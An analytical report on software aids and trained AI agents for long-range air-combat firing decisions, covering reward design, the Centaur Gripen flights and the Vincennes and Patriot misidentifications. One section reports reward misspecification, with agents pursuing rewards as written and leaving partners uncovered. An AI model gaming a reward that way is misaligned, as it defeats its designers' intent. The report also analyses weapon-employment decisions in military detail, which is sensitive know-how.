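The kill probabilities can also change the advice. The standard formula treats misses as independent, which overstates the value of a second missile against the same enemy pilot. If both missiles missed 16 per cent of the time instead of 9, sending both at A would be worth 8.4, and firing one at each target would again be slightly better. Norkin points out that firing one at a time, and stopping after a hit, gives the same chance of success with fewer missiles on average. In the example, the pilot would still have a 0.91 chance against A but would use an average of 1.3 missiles. This requires time for a second shot and a way to see the result of the first, and BVR pilots often have neither.

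Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to assigning weapons to targets. According to *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel et al., 2026), a direct approach needs tens of minutes or more for 200 weapons and 200 targets, but newer exact methods can solve problems with more than 10,000 of each. These methods also handle targets that appear at random, by re-solving the problem as the situation develops. A flight of fighters with a dozen missiles presents a much smaller problem.

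Determining the values that the assignment program uses is the hard part. Pytlak and colleagues describe a cycle of four steps: threat assessment, target selection, assignment and a check of the results. Threat assessment often combines one model that classifies the type of aircraft with another that infers its intent from its path, history and distance from the defended area. If those models mistake a transport for a bomber, the assignment program receives the wrong value and calculates the best assignment for that value.

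Their basic version also requires every launcher to be assigned to a target, so the program cannot recommend holding a missile back. Norkin's version allows unused missiles, but unless it includes a penalty for using them, each additional missile always adds a little to the expected total, so the program will use them all. An operator who saw only the resulting plan could easily mistake it for a judgement that every missile should be fired.

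Some aids set the values by ranking threats. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) weights factors such as range, speed, aircraft type and intent by comparing them in pairs. In its simulations, a cargo aircraft that intends to attack and is very close to the defended site ranks above a Su-27, a far more lethal fighter, at long range.

That order is sensible if the intent is known. But in a real air-defence centre, someone would have to infer it, and a wrong inference about a nearby cargo aircraft could put a civilian crew near the top of the list. The paper's examples are also rough. One has A-10s, which are slow ground-attack aircraft, flying at Mach 2.5, more than three times their real top speed.

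### Weighing the risk to the shooter

None of the objectives so far includes the danger to the aircraft that fires. Scukins, Klein and colleagues, a group at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, have worked on that part of the decision. *Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion* (2024) describes an aid they built for the operator of an uncrewed aircraft with several missiles coming towards it. They argue that operators in this position tend to concentrate on the most serious threat and lose track of the others.

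The aid evaluates eight escape manoeuvres, one for each main compass direction. For each direction, the researchers simulated 50,000 encounters with a single missile and trained a neural network to predict the miss distance, the closest the missile would come. If there are several missiles, the software runs each direction's network for every missile and keeps the smallest result. It shows the results as a coloured ring around a symbol of the aircraft. For example, a predicted miss of 2 kilometres might be green and one of 50 metres red. The calculation for six missiles takes 0.178 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor.

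The Swedish software can identify the safest direction, but its ring display doesn't rate how well each direction serves the mission. Scukins and colleagues leave that judgment to the operator, because the lowest-risk option is often to abandon the mission. In their three-missile example, south is safest, but east is also fairly safe and might keep an opponent in view of the aircraft's radar. Leaving the choice to the operator makes this trade-off visible but takes some of the operator's time. The defensive index takes nearly the opposite approach, combining everything into one number and leaving out survival.

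Whoever assigns the display's colours to miss distances decides how close is too close. The display also uses only the smallest miss distance, so three missiles expected to pass at 500 metres get the same colour as one, even though three give more chances for an estimate to be wrong.

To allow for sensor error, the software can sample many possible values for the launch data and show either the average result or a cautious one, such as a miss distance of more than 5 kilometres "with 90% certainty". That percentage accounts for errors in where, when and how fast the missile was launched, but not for a mistake about the type of missile. The researchers say their predictions will be too optimistic if the opponent's missiles are better than assumed.

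The network can also be wrong about launches outside the range covered by its training, which was 40 to 80 kilometres. In an example with six missiles fired from further away, its estimate was overconfident. The ring's colours do not show whether an estimate is well supported.

In another example, four missiles arrive from close range and every direction on the ring is red. Scukins and colleagues suggest that the operator might then fire all remaining weapons before losing the aircraft. An aid that gives no firing advice can therefore lead to a launch, when there is little time to check whether each target is a proper one. The ring would look the same for a crewed fighter, but the decision would also have to account for the risk to the pilot's life.

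*Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness* presents simulated examples but no trial with operators. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funded part of the work, published a summary by the project members, *Artificial Wingman and Co-pilot 2* (2024). It reports that fighter pilots at Saab gave positive feedback and that the company was considering the concept for its development environment. According to the summary, the project began as research on fully autonomous systems and moved to decision support because that could serve both pilots and autonomous aircraft. Scukins's doctoral thesis, *Data-Driven Methods for Enhanced Situation Awareness in Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2025), extends the approach to any number of friendly and enemy aircraft.

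### A zone, a percentage, a ranking or a cue

Software can present the same calculation to the pilot in several forms, each of which omits something different. An engagement zone drawn on a map shows how far the aircraft is from a good shot and whether the situation is improving. It doesn't show the assumption about how the target will react, and the pilot must still choose the objective.

Experiments suggest that the choice of which zones to display affects how pilots fight. In *Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat*, military pilots fought each other in a BVR simulator using displays that showed both sides' missile zones, only the enemy's, or, as a control, neither. Pilots attacked best and understood the situation better when they saw both sides' zones, but they evaded best when they saw only the enemy's.

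One plausible explanation is that seeing their own reach drew the pilots' attention towards shooting. If so, a designer who picks one permanent display is also choosing whether to favour attack or survival. Stedmon and Selcon tested how much of the zone pilots need to see. They compared the full shape with simpler formats along one or two axes and, in a second experiment, with a circle. They measured response times, errors, memory and pilots' ratings of their own awareness, and concluded that the simpler formats may well be useful.

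A percentage is more compact than a zone but easier to misread. A pilot may take "60%" as a frequency when it is a weighted score, as in the defensive index. Resampling with SMOTE can also make percentages misleading, because it makes kills as common as misses in the training data, when only about one in eight shots in the simulation was a kill. The raw percentages from a model trained that way would generally be too high, and someone would have to correct them before a pilot saw them.

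A ranking shows which target is worth more, but not how much more. In the example with two targets, A comes first whether B is worth 6 or 3, so the operator would see the same list even though the best use of the missiles differs. A ranked list is useful for deciding what to look at next, but it is a poor basis for deciding how many missiles to fire.

A "shoot" cue is the quickest form of advice to read, but it gives the pilot the least information. To produce one, software has to compare an estimate with a threshold that reflects the whole objective: the value of the target, the value of the missile and the risk the pilot should accept. With a threshold of 0.5, the cue would appear at an estimate of 0.51 but not at 0.49, although a gap that small could easily come from error in the estimate. Showing the estimate and the threshold next to the cue would at least let the pilot see when the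 two were close, if there was time to look.

A newer form of advice is a written answer to a pilot's question. Dantas (2026), in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, describes MATE, a tool that works without a network connection. It searches tactical manuals for relevant passages and uses a language model to write an answer from them. Three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated its answers to five questions, and average scores ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5 depending on the language model. Dantas suggests using it in training, simulators and possibly onboard systems.

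The objective in this case comes from whoever wrote the manual, perhaps years earlier and for a different opponent. The evaluation found that the tool's main weakness was the relevance of the passages it retrieved. A pilot with a minute to spare could check the source of a doubtful answer, but during an engagement it would be hard to recognize that a fluent answer was based on the wrong passage.

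## What changes when a trained agent picks the manoeuvre and the moment to fire?

With the aids described so far, the pilot still decides where to fly and when to shoot. A learned agent can steer the aircraft into position and choose when to fire. People set its objective before training, as a reward, but they do not need to specify the kill probability at which it should fire.

### How an agent learns when to fire

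Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, a list of numbers describing the situation, and picks an action. The simulator computes the result and returns a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. Over thousands or millions of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the function that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward.

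In BVR Sim, the simulator built by Sun and Tan, the agent observes a table with a row of 40 numbers for each aircraft and missile, including its position, speed, side and weapons. In the standard scenarios the agent acts every 0.4 seconds. It picks one of 15 changes of heading (up to 45 degrees either way), one of 15 changes of height, one of 9 changes of speed, and whether to fire, for 4,050 possible combinations. Conventional flight-control software then moves the control surfaces and the throttle, so the agent does not have to learn to keep the aircraft in the air.

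Firing is harder to learn than steering because few steps involve a shot. A ten-minute fight has 1,500 steps, and an aircraft with six missiles can fire on at most six of them. If a missile takes half a minute to arrive, the agent makes about 75 more choices before the result is known, and the algorithm has to work out which of them contributed to a hit. The agent also can't undo a launch, whereas it can correct a bad turn at the next step. An untrained agent that chose at random would ask to fire on half of its steps. Once it had a target, it could use up six missiles in about five seconds and learn nothing more about shooting until the next fight.

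Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way. Besides the final win or loss, BVR Sim has reward terms for closing on the opponent, height advantage, evading missiles and survival. It also has penalties for launching a missile and for launching twice at the same target. Each term has a weight, which the designer can set to zero.

These weights affect how readily the agent fires, and so do technical settings that seem unrelated to shooting. In the earlier example, a hit earned 10 points and a launch lost 3, so the threshold for firing was a kill probability of 0.3. But training algorithms usually discount later rewards, often by a factor of 0.99 per step. A hit 75 steps after launch then counts for only 0.99⁷⁵, or 47 per cent, of its value, while the launch penalty counts in full, so the threshold rises to 0.64. If the agent acted every five seconds instead, the same hit would be six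 steps away and the threshold would be 0.32, so an engineer could double the threshold just by changing how often the agent acts.

### One policy that flies and fires

Sun and Tan tested their set-up in one-on-one fights against an opponent that followed fixed rules. They trained one agent on only the F-16 and another on five types of fighter. Both agents learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. Each agent fought 960 times in each aircraft. The table gives the percentage of fights won.

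| Who made the decisions | F-16 | F-15 | F/A-18 | F-22 | F-4N | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on the F-16 | 52.8 | 47.4 | 22.0 | 80.1 | 32.5 | 47.0 |
| Same agent, with F-16 control settings in every aircraft | 53.1 | 24.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 26.0 | 21.2 |
| Agent trained on all five | 65.9 | 52.9 | 33.5 | 77.1 | 47.1 | 55.3 |
| Written rules | 31.9 | 3.8 | 11.4 | 44.3 | 8.8 | 20.0 |

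Both agents beat the written rules in every aircraft when the control settings were right. This is evidence in favour of learning, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage, because the agents could adapt to this opponent during training and the rules could not.

The table provides much less evidence about firing. In the F-22, the agent trained on the F-16 won 80 per cent of its fights with the right control settings and none with the wrong ones, although its policy for when to fire was the same in both cases. A win rate measures aircraft, flight control, manoeuvre and launch together, so an agent could win through good flying while wasting its missiles. Testing the firing decision would require the same manoeuvres with a different launch rule, or at least a count of missiles used per kill, and Sun and Tan report neither. They present the results as a check that the simulator works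 with different aircraft, and only the totals survive from the original runs.

The agent decides when to fire, but the simulator's own logic picks the target. This makes no difference with one opponent, but with several, the agent could manoeuvre for a shot at one aircraft while the logic sends the missile at another. An operator approving the decision to fire would need to know which aircraft it referred to.

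### A learned part inside written rules

The 2026 summary of the Brazilian research programme by Dantas and colleagues describes a more cautious design. Each simulated fighter follows a behaviour tree, a set of written rules that checks conditions in order of priority and selects a behaviour, such as avoiding a collision or returning to base. A learned policy replaced the node for engaging an opponent, while the rules for patrol, formation flying and reacting to threats stayed the same.

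The policy trained in fights between two pairs of F-16s, each aircraft carrying six missiles. The pairs started head-on at 25,000 feet, between 20 and 60 nautical miles apart, and stayed at that height throughout. In one version, the policy controlled only the leader of the blue pair, while its wingman and both red aircraft followed rules written by experts. In the other, both blue aircraft used the same policy.

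The policy chooses a heading and an airspeed and holds them for about five seconds, but it does not choose when to fire. Its observation includes the angles, distances and speed differences between the aircraft but no missile count, so it could not save a missile for later even if it controlled the launch.

The main part of the reward compares where the two sides are pointing. For each pair of opponents, it takes the angle by which the red aircraft's nose points away from the blue aircraft, subtracts the angle by which blue's nose points away from red, and divides by 180 degrees. The result is 1 if blue points straight at a red aircraft that is flying directly away, 0 if they meet head-on, and −1 if the positions are reversed. The reward averages this over all four pairs. A smaller part rewards being faster than the nearest opponent while holding a better angle.

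Neither part of the reward depends on a hit or a loss. The agent therefore gets useful feedback at every step instead of having to wait for rare, delayed results. But this teaches the agent to reach good positions, which is only part of winning a missile fight.

The researchers compared four algorithms, training each five times for 500,000 steps. PPO had the highest reward in both versions and also had short fights, which the researchers take as a sign of decisive engagements. That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because a fight ended when any aircraft on either side was destroyed, and the published results report rewards and durations but not wins.

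Fighter pilots from the Brazilian Air Force also watched recordings of the PPO agents. They recognized mutual support, coordinated manoeuvres and changes of target from their own training, although no rule required the agents to cooperate. Their opinion is useful because they would probably have noticed an agent obviously exploiting a flaw in the simulator. But an agent that looks competent in a recording can still time a shot badly, and the pilots gave no scores for comparing the agents with the written rules.

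Dantas and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The fights are two-dimensional, so the agents never trade height for speed or climb to give a missile more energy. The opponents do not adapt, so the policy may have learned to beat one predictable enemy. The researchers have run the policy only in simulation and have not yet tested it with real aircraft software or hardware.

The design lets engineers inspect much of the system. They can read the rules for avoiding a collision, check that they take priority over the learned node, and see from a log which behaviour was active at any moment, but they can't see why the policy chose a heading of 040 degrees over 060. BVR Sim can report how much each reward term contributed to the score, which helps a designer find out what the training encouraged but doesn't explain a particular shot.

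The handover between the rules and the policy also needs checking. In training, the fight ended as soon as a higher-priority node took over, for example to avoid a missile. The policy was therefore never trained to resume a fight after a defensive turn, when the aircraft might be slow and pointing the wrong way. The rules and the policy could each work well separately and still fail when control returns to the policy.

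### When the reward asks for the wrong thing

An agent pursues the reward as written, which may differ from what its designers wanted. The Brazilian researchers saw this in early tests, when they rewarded each aircraft for its own success, such as closing on an opponent or improving its angle. The two agents pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered, because no term in the reward gave either one a reason to protect its partner. After the researchers switched to a reward for the whole team, the agents began to cooperate in ways that the pilots later recognized.

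Few cases from air combat are documented, and this one comes from tests that Dantas and colleagues describe as preliminary and qualitative, without a controlled comparison. BVR Sim penalises repeated launches, which suggests that Sun and Tan expected agents to waste missiles, but they do not describe an agent that did.

Training an agent to copy a human expert avoids having to write a reward. The Brazilian group also trained networks on 30 simulator recordings of a pilot flying a pop-up attack, a climb from low level followed by a dive at a ground target. With full flight data, the best network accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the pilot's control movements in recordings it had not seen. With only basic instrument readings, the figure fell to 67 per cent. The network learned how to move the controls and throttle, not when to release a weapon. To learn the firing decision this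 way, it would need many examples of good pilots choosing to shoot and, just as important, choosing to wait.

### Centaur and the Gripen flights of 2025

In May and June 2025, a trained agent called Centaur flew a real Gripen E fighter in BVR exercises and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The Swedish company Saab makes the Gripen E, and the German defence company Helsing makes Centaur. Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV, paid for the work, called Project Beyond. Saab first presented the project in November 2024, according to Jennings's *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*.

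*AI on wings* (Nilsson, 2025), a set of slides by Saab's head of advanced programmes, dates the start of the work to 1 January 2025 and the first flight to 28 May. Helsing produced a new version of the agent every week. Each version took three or four days to train and gained about 30 years of simulated flying. Saab tried each one in a Gripen simulator and sent Helsing its findings. Helsing uses self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. This addresses one weakness of the Brazilian set-up, but an agent that has fought only its own copies may still meet a human tactic that none of them used.

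The main scenario had two aircraft armed with missiles inside a fixed combat area, each supported by a radar aircraft outside that area. Centaur faced a single opponent, known in advance, so it did not have to choose or identify a target. Nilsson lists rules of engagement among the agent's inputs, but this scenario did little to test whether it could apply them.

Helsing (2025) reports that once the pilot switched Centaur on, the agent had full control of the aircraft's manoeuvres, using data from the Gripen's own sensors. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. A second Gripen, flown by a human pilot, played the opponent. Saab (2025) reports three flights, the third of which, on 3 June, was a series of encounters with a real Gripen D. The team varied the starting distances and speeds, and cut off data from the command system to test how Centaur performed without it.

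Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports that the first two flights took place "via a simulator", whereas Saab describes all three as flights in the Gripen E. Perhaps the Gripen E flew against a simulated opponent in the first two, which would explain why Saab stresses that the opponent in the third was real.

The missiles were certainly simulated. The companies do not say so explicitly in their announcements, but TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes the weapons that way, and Nilsson puts "shot down" in quotation marks when he refers to the test pilot. The radar tracking, the movements of both aircraft in the third flight and the human opponent's reactions were real. Whether a missile would have hit was still a calculation that depended on assumptions about the missile.

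It is less clear what the pilot did with the advice. In Saab's English announcement, reprinted in Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), Centaur "cued the pilot to fire". In the Swedish version, it gave the pilot instructions to fire, and Helsing calls them "fire commands". The wording matters for oversight because a pilot can ignore a cue more comfortably than a command. None of the three accounts includes how long the pilot had to respond, whether the pilot ever refused, or what Centaur did after any refusal. The flights therefore showed that an agent could produce firing advice in a real cockpit, but gave no public evidence that a person could check it.

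The companies announced the flights as a success but gave no score. The only result to emerge came four months later in Nilsson's slides, where he answers "Who won?" with "50/50…in May". He leaves open how the agent would do after another 150 years of simulated training. He does not give the number of encounters, so the result means little. If each side won five of ten, the agent's true chance of winning could plausibly be anywhere between about 19 and 81 per cent. An even score would still be impressive for five months of work, but it would not show whether Centaur timed its shots well or made up for poor ones with its flying.

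Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer, who flew with the Centaur agent, told reporters that it was "not a given" that a human pilot would win. According to TWZ, he also expects that pilots who still have a chance will quickly lose it. He has a commercial interest in the agent.

### Later flights and the American programmes

Saab has since flown agents of its own. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) reports that one of them controlled a Gripen E in BVR scenarios and that Saab considers this ability validated in real flight. The report does not give a win rate or describe who decided to fire. According to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026), the company has tested its agents aboard the Gripen E for around two years. That must be an overestimate, because Saab described the Centaur flights, only 17 months earlier, as the first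 with AI in a Gripen E.

Nilsson told journalists in October 2026 that Saab's agents were ready for operational use, and that the only delay was the time Sweden's air force and FMV needed to absorb them, which he thought might take months or a few years. AIN reports that Saab's new computing centre can run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time older equipment took to run it 1,200 times. The extra training should help an agent find better tactics within the simulator, but it won't correct a mistake in the simulator's model of a missile.

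Most published US test flights have focused on flying the aircraft. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. AI agents flew it twelve times in December 2022, according to The Aviationist's *DARPA Awards BAE Systems $4 Million for Autonomous Beyond Visual Range Air* (2024). Agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory fought one-on-one beyond-visual-range engagements, and agents from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fought at close range. The agents manoeuvred tactically while staying inside the airspace boundaries, but the flights did not test when to launch a missile.

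The X-62A, with a pilot aboard in case the software failed, also fought a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Fast, precise control is an advantage at close range, where both sides can see each other. The dogfight is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle a BVR shot, where it has to commit a missile based on a radar track and then wait.

DARPA's AIR programme (Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements) deals with BVR combat directly. In 2024 the agency gave BAE Systems, a defence company, a $4 million contract for the first phase. The initial plan was to develop the agents on crewed F-16s and then move them to an uncrewed combat aircraft. BAE also aimed to use machine learning to build better models of sensors, weapons and electronic warfare. Neither BVR Sim nor PoKER fully models electronic warfare, so this modelling work could matter as much for the quality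 of firing decisions as the agents themselves.

By November 2026, software was also flying groups of uncrewed fighters. In *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, Stassis (2026) reports that Hivemind, software from the US company Shield AI, enabled CCAs to fly in formation and carry out BVR tactics against other aircraft for the first time. Aircraft need this kind of coordination to divide targets among themselves and support each other's missiles. A test of firing decisions would also have to record when the software would have fired, at which target, and whether experienced pilots would have agreed.

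### What a learned agent adds, and what it hides

The strongest argument for learned agents is that they can learn when to wait, which the launch-timing models cannot advise on. In training, an agent sometimes fires and sometimes waits, and it learns from the rewards which worked better. It can also learn a turn that makes the later shot possible. A table of missile ranges cannot do that, and people would struggle to write rules for every combination of height, speed and distance.

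Another benefit is a lighter workload for the pilot. Johan Segertoft, who runs Saab's Gripen business, told reporters that an agent gives the pilot "a lot of free brain power" for other tasks, while the pilot remains in command. In a single-seat fighter, that could leave more time to question an identification or talk to a controller. But the pilot could also follow the geometry of the fight less closely and be less able to judge a cue when it comes.

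The Aviationist argues that BVR combat suits AI better than some other missions because parts of it, such as searching for, tracking and engaging "verified adversary assets", need little understanding of context. That is fair for tracking and for the timing of a shot. But "verified" implies that someone has already identified the aircraft, and the simulators build in the same assumption by labelling every aircraft red or blue. An agent trained only in such fights has never encountered an airliner or been rewarded for holding fire because a track was doubtful.

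A trained agent's assumption about how the target will react is also harder to see and change than PoKER's, because the agent learns it from the opponents it trains against. If those opponents were slow to turn away from a missile, long shots worked well in training, and the agent will tend to fire from too far away at a pilot who reacts at once. There may be no single number to correct, so engineers would have to notice the problem, change the training opponents and retrain the agent.

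Combining the manoeuvre and the shot in one agent also makes a cue to fire harder to refuse. The agent may have spent the previous minute flying towards a position that is good only if the aircraft then fires. A pilot who declines could be left close to an armed opponent, with no missile in flight to force that opponent to defend. In BVR Sim, a decision to fire leads to a launch whenever a target and a missile are available. In a cockpit, the pilot may take three seconds to respond or may refuse, and an agent trained without delays or refusals would not have learned what to do next. Designers could include both in the simulation and reward the agent for keeping an escape route open until the pilot has decided.

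## How is a target identified, and what happened when fielded systems got it wrong?

In a real engagement, someone has to identify each aircraft, usually from several pieces of weak evidence, because aircraft aren't labelled friendly or hostile as they are in a simulator. Ships and ground-based air-defence batteries have the longest record of doing this with the help of software. Their worst mistakes led to official investigations, some of which compare what the system recorded with what the crew believed.

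### Inferring identity without seeing the aircraft

The most direct way to identify an aircraft is with an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a coded radio signal that a transponder on the other aircraft answers automatically. There are several kinds of reply, called modes. Airliners and military aircraft both use Mode 3, in which the aircraft sends a four-digit code assigned by air traffic control. Mode 2 is a military mode. Mode 5, which US forces now use, is encrypted, so an enemy can't easily imitate it.

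A valid Mode 5 reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply does not show that it is hostile. Even a working transponder may have the wrong codes, or its reply may reach the ship without appearing on the operator's screen. Airliners do not carry Mode 5. Operators therefore also look at other clues.

| Clue | What it can suggest | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Radar echo | An aircraft's shape and moving engine parts affect the echo, which can point to a type | Both sides may fly the same type, and some viewing angles reveal little |
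| The aircraft's own radar signals | A fighter's radar can give away its type | An aircraft with its radar off gives no clue |
| Point of origin | A track from an enemy airfield is more likely to be hostile | Airliners and fighters share some airfields |
| Flight path | Airliners usually climb steadily and keep to a corridor | An attacker can use the same corridor |
| Airspace rules | Friendly aircraft should keep to agreed routes, heights and times | Plans change, and some units may not hear of it |
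| Reports from others | Other ships and aircraft may already know what the track is | A data link can fail, or can spread a wrong label |

One clue is seldom enough to identify a target, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a ship is tracking 90 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones, and IFF fails for one friendly aircraft in ten. Nine friendly aircraft and all ten hostile ones are then silent, so if the crew fired at every silent track, almost half its targets would be friendly. Suppose the crew also uses a radar-echo test that wrongly marks one friendly aircraft in ten as hostile and correctly marks nine hostile ones in ten. If the test's errors are unrelated to the IFF failures, about one friendly aircraft and nine hostile ones are both silent and marked hostile, so firing only at those would cut the friendly share to about one in ten.

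This is the main reason rules of engagement have often required more than one kind of evidence. But the benefit depends on their errors being independent. If both results pass through the same faulty computer, all nine silent friends might fail the second test too, and the operator would see two pieces of evidence that are no stronger than one.

The mix of traffic also matters. When a carrier's aircraft are coming home, perhaps 98 tracks in 100 are friendly. At the same rate of IFF failure, about ten friends and two enemies don't reply, so five out of six tracks that don't reply are friendly.

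Waiting to collect more evidence can also lead to deaths. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the US frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. US commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules emphasizing that they did not have to wait until someone shot at them, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). In the summer of 1988 another US ship in the Gulf shot down an Iran Air airliner.

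### Semi-automatic and automatic engagement

Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, connects a ship's radar, displays and missiles. Patriot is a US Army ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In both systems, the crew can choose how much of an engagement to leave to software.

In a semi-automatic mode, the software tracks and classifies objects, ranks the threats and prepares a shot, and an operator decides whether to launch. In an automatic mode, the software launches at any track that meets conditions set in advance, unless an operator stops it. Aegis crews call these conditions a doctrine. A hypothetical doctrine might cover every track that comes within 30 kilometres of the ship, flies low and fast towards it and gives no friendly reply.

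The automatic modes are mainly for attacks by many missiles at once. A missile that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 83 seconds. A crew might have time to examine one such track, but probably not six.

The mode determines whether the operator or the software starts the launch, but software may classify the track in either mode. In semi-automatic mode, the operator presses the button, but the software may already have labelled the track as a missile, and the operator may have little other information.

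Software can also prevent a launch. Kevin Eyer, a retired US Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the system automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge to the target before any missile shot. If the target gives a valid reply, he writes, the system will not let the ship fire at it.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

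On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that fighters also used. The ship's computers recorded the sensor data and which buttons operators pressed, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could compare the crew's memories with the recordings.

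The sensor data were accurate and show the airliner climbing steadily from take-off inside a 20-mile-wide civil air corridor, while its transponder sent the Mode 3 code the tower had assigned. It was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. Aegis had not classified it as a fighter. In his review of the report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, points out that nobody had advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types.

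The crew had reasons to expect an enemy. US ships had standing orders to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and there had been intelligence warnings of an attack over the 4 July weekend. About three minutes after take-off, an operator's IFF display showed a Mode 2 reply with a code linked in the ship's intelligence to Iranian F-14 fighters.

The airliner was not sending Mode 2. The display accepted replies only from a chosen distance. The operator had set this to the area around Bandar Abbas, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away. The Mode 2 reply the crew saw may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground, with unusual atmospheric conditions carrying the signal further than normal. The reply appeared only once, but the crew entered the track as an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial aircraft, but the others did not pursue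 the idea.

Shortly before the launch, a petty officer helping to maintain the air picture reported over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his console must have shown it climbing. The senior air-defence officer beside the captain passed the report on without checking the same figures on his own console.

General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, also reviewed the investigation. He thought the most reasonable explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which a tired and frightened person who expects an attack rejects data that do not fit. The ship's large displays may have made this easier because they could not show altitude in real time. To see whether a track was climbing, the crew had to compare numbers on a smaller read-out.

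Captain Will Rogers told the task force commander that an Iranian F-14 was approaching, and received permission to engage it at 20 nautical miles if it ignored warnings. Requiring permission provided little extra protection, because the commander was relying on the same mistaken identification. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was not emitting radar signals, then turned the firing key when it was about 10 miles away.

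The investigators counted seven minutes and five seconds from the first detection to the decision. Rogers had known of the aircraft for about four of those minutes, and Crist estimated that he effectively had less than one minute to decide. During that time his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and it was heeling over in a sharp turn.

Crowe and Crist both concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he had been told, but they disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought that the last one, that the aircraft was descending, "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that any single item would have changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

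If Crowe is right, the rule was a bigger problem than the misread displays. Under it, a track from a shared airfield was initially presumed hostile, and a Mode 3 reply could not clear it because an attacker could send one too. Staying in the corridor did little to help. The airliner's crew could best have cleared themselves by answering a radio warning, but five of the nine warnings counted in the executive summary went out on a military distress frequency. Crowe considered the crew negligent for not monitoring the international distress frequency. Crist ordered a correction to the rule about tracks from Iran.

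Another US ship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and had similar data, having also tracked the airliner's course and received its Mode 3 code. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* recounts that the crew of the Sides correctly judged the aircraft non-hostile, but only seconds before the Vincennes launched. The aircraft was heading for the Vincennes, however, so doubt was much more dangerous for her crew than for the crew of the Sides.

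Crowe's first public account repeated the crew's errors. He described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty's report corrected the speed, the descent and the corridor. The crew's sincere testimony pointed to an attack, so without the recordings the investigators might never have established that the radar data were correct.

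### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot cases began with a misclassification by the system. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning at night to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

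For the crew, that label meant a missile was heading for their own radar. They sent an IFF challenge and received no reply because the Tornado's IFF had failed. The classification and the missing reply looked like two pieces of evidence for an attack, but neither was reliable. The battery's full communications equipment had also not yet arrived, so the crew could not see the wider air picture, in which other units might have recognized the Tornado.

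The battery's crew made the decision themselves, under rules that allowed them to fire in self-defence, and had about a minute to make it. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was heading for them, so waiting would have seemed reckless.

Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported the board's findings to Parliament, gave the misidentification as the immediate cause but stressed that it was not the only one. Besides the failed IFF, the contributory factors included Patriot's "wide classification criteria" (quoted in The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado*, 2004). Choosing wide criteria involves the same trade-off between precision and recall as launch advice does. They make the system less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile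 but more likely to mistake a descending aircraft for one. That might be sensible for a battery facing heavy missile attack, but far more friendly aircraft than Iraqi missiles were flying over Kuwait in 2003.

Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system displayed the aircraft as a ballistic missile, which again left its operators very little time to question the classification. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, the system was in automatic mode with the launchers on standby, and it fired after a commander ordered the launchers made ready. If so, the commander's order had the effect of an order to fire, even though it sounded like preparation.

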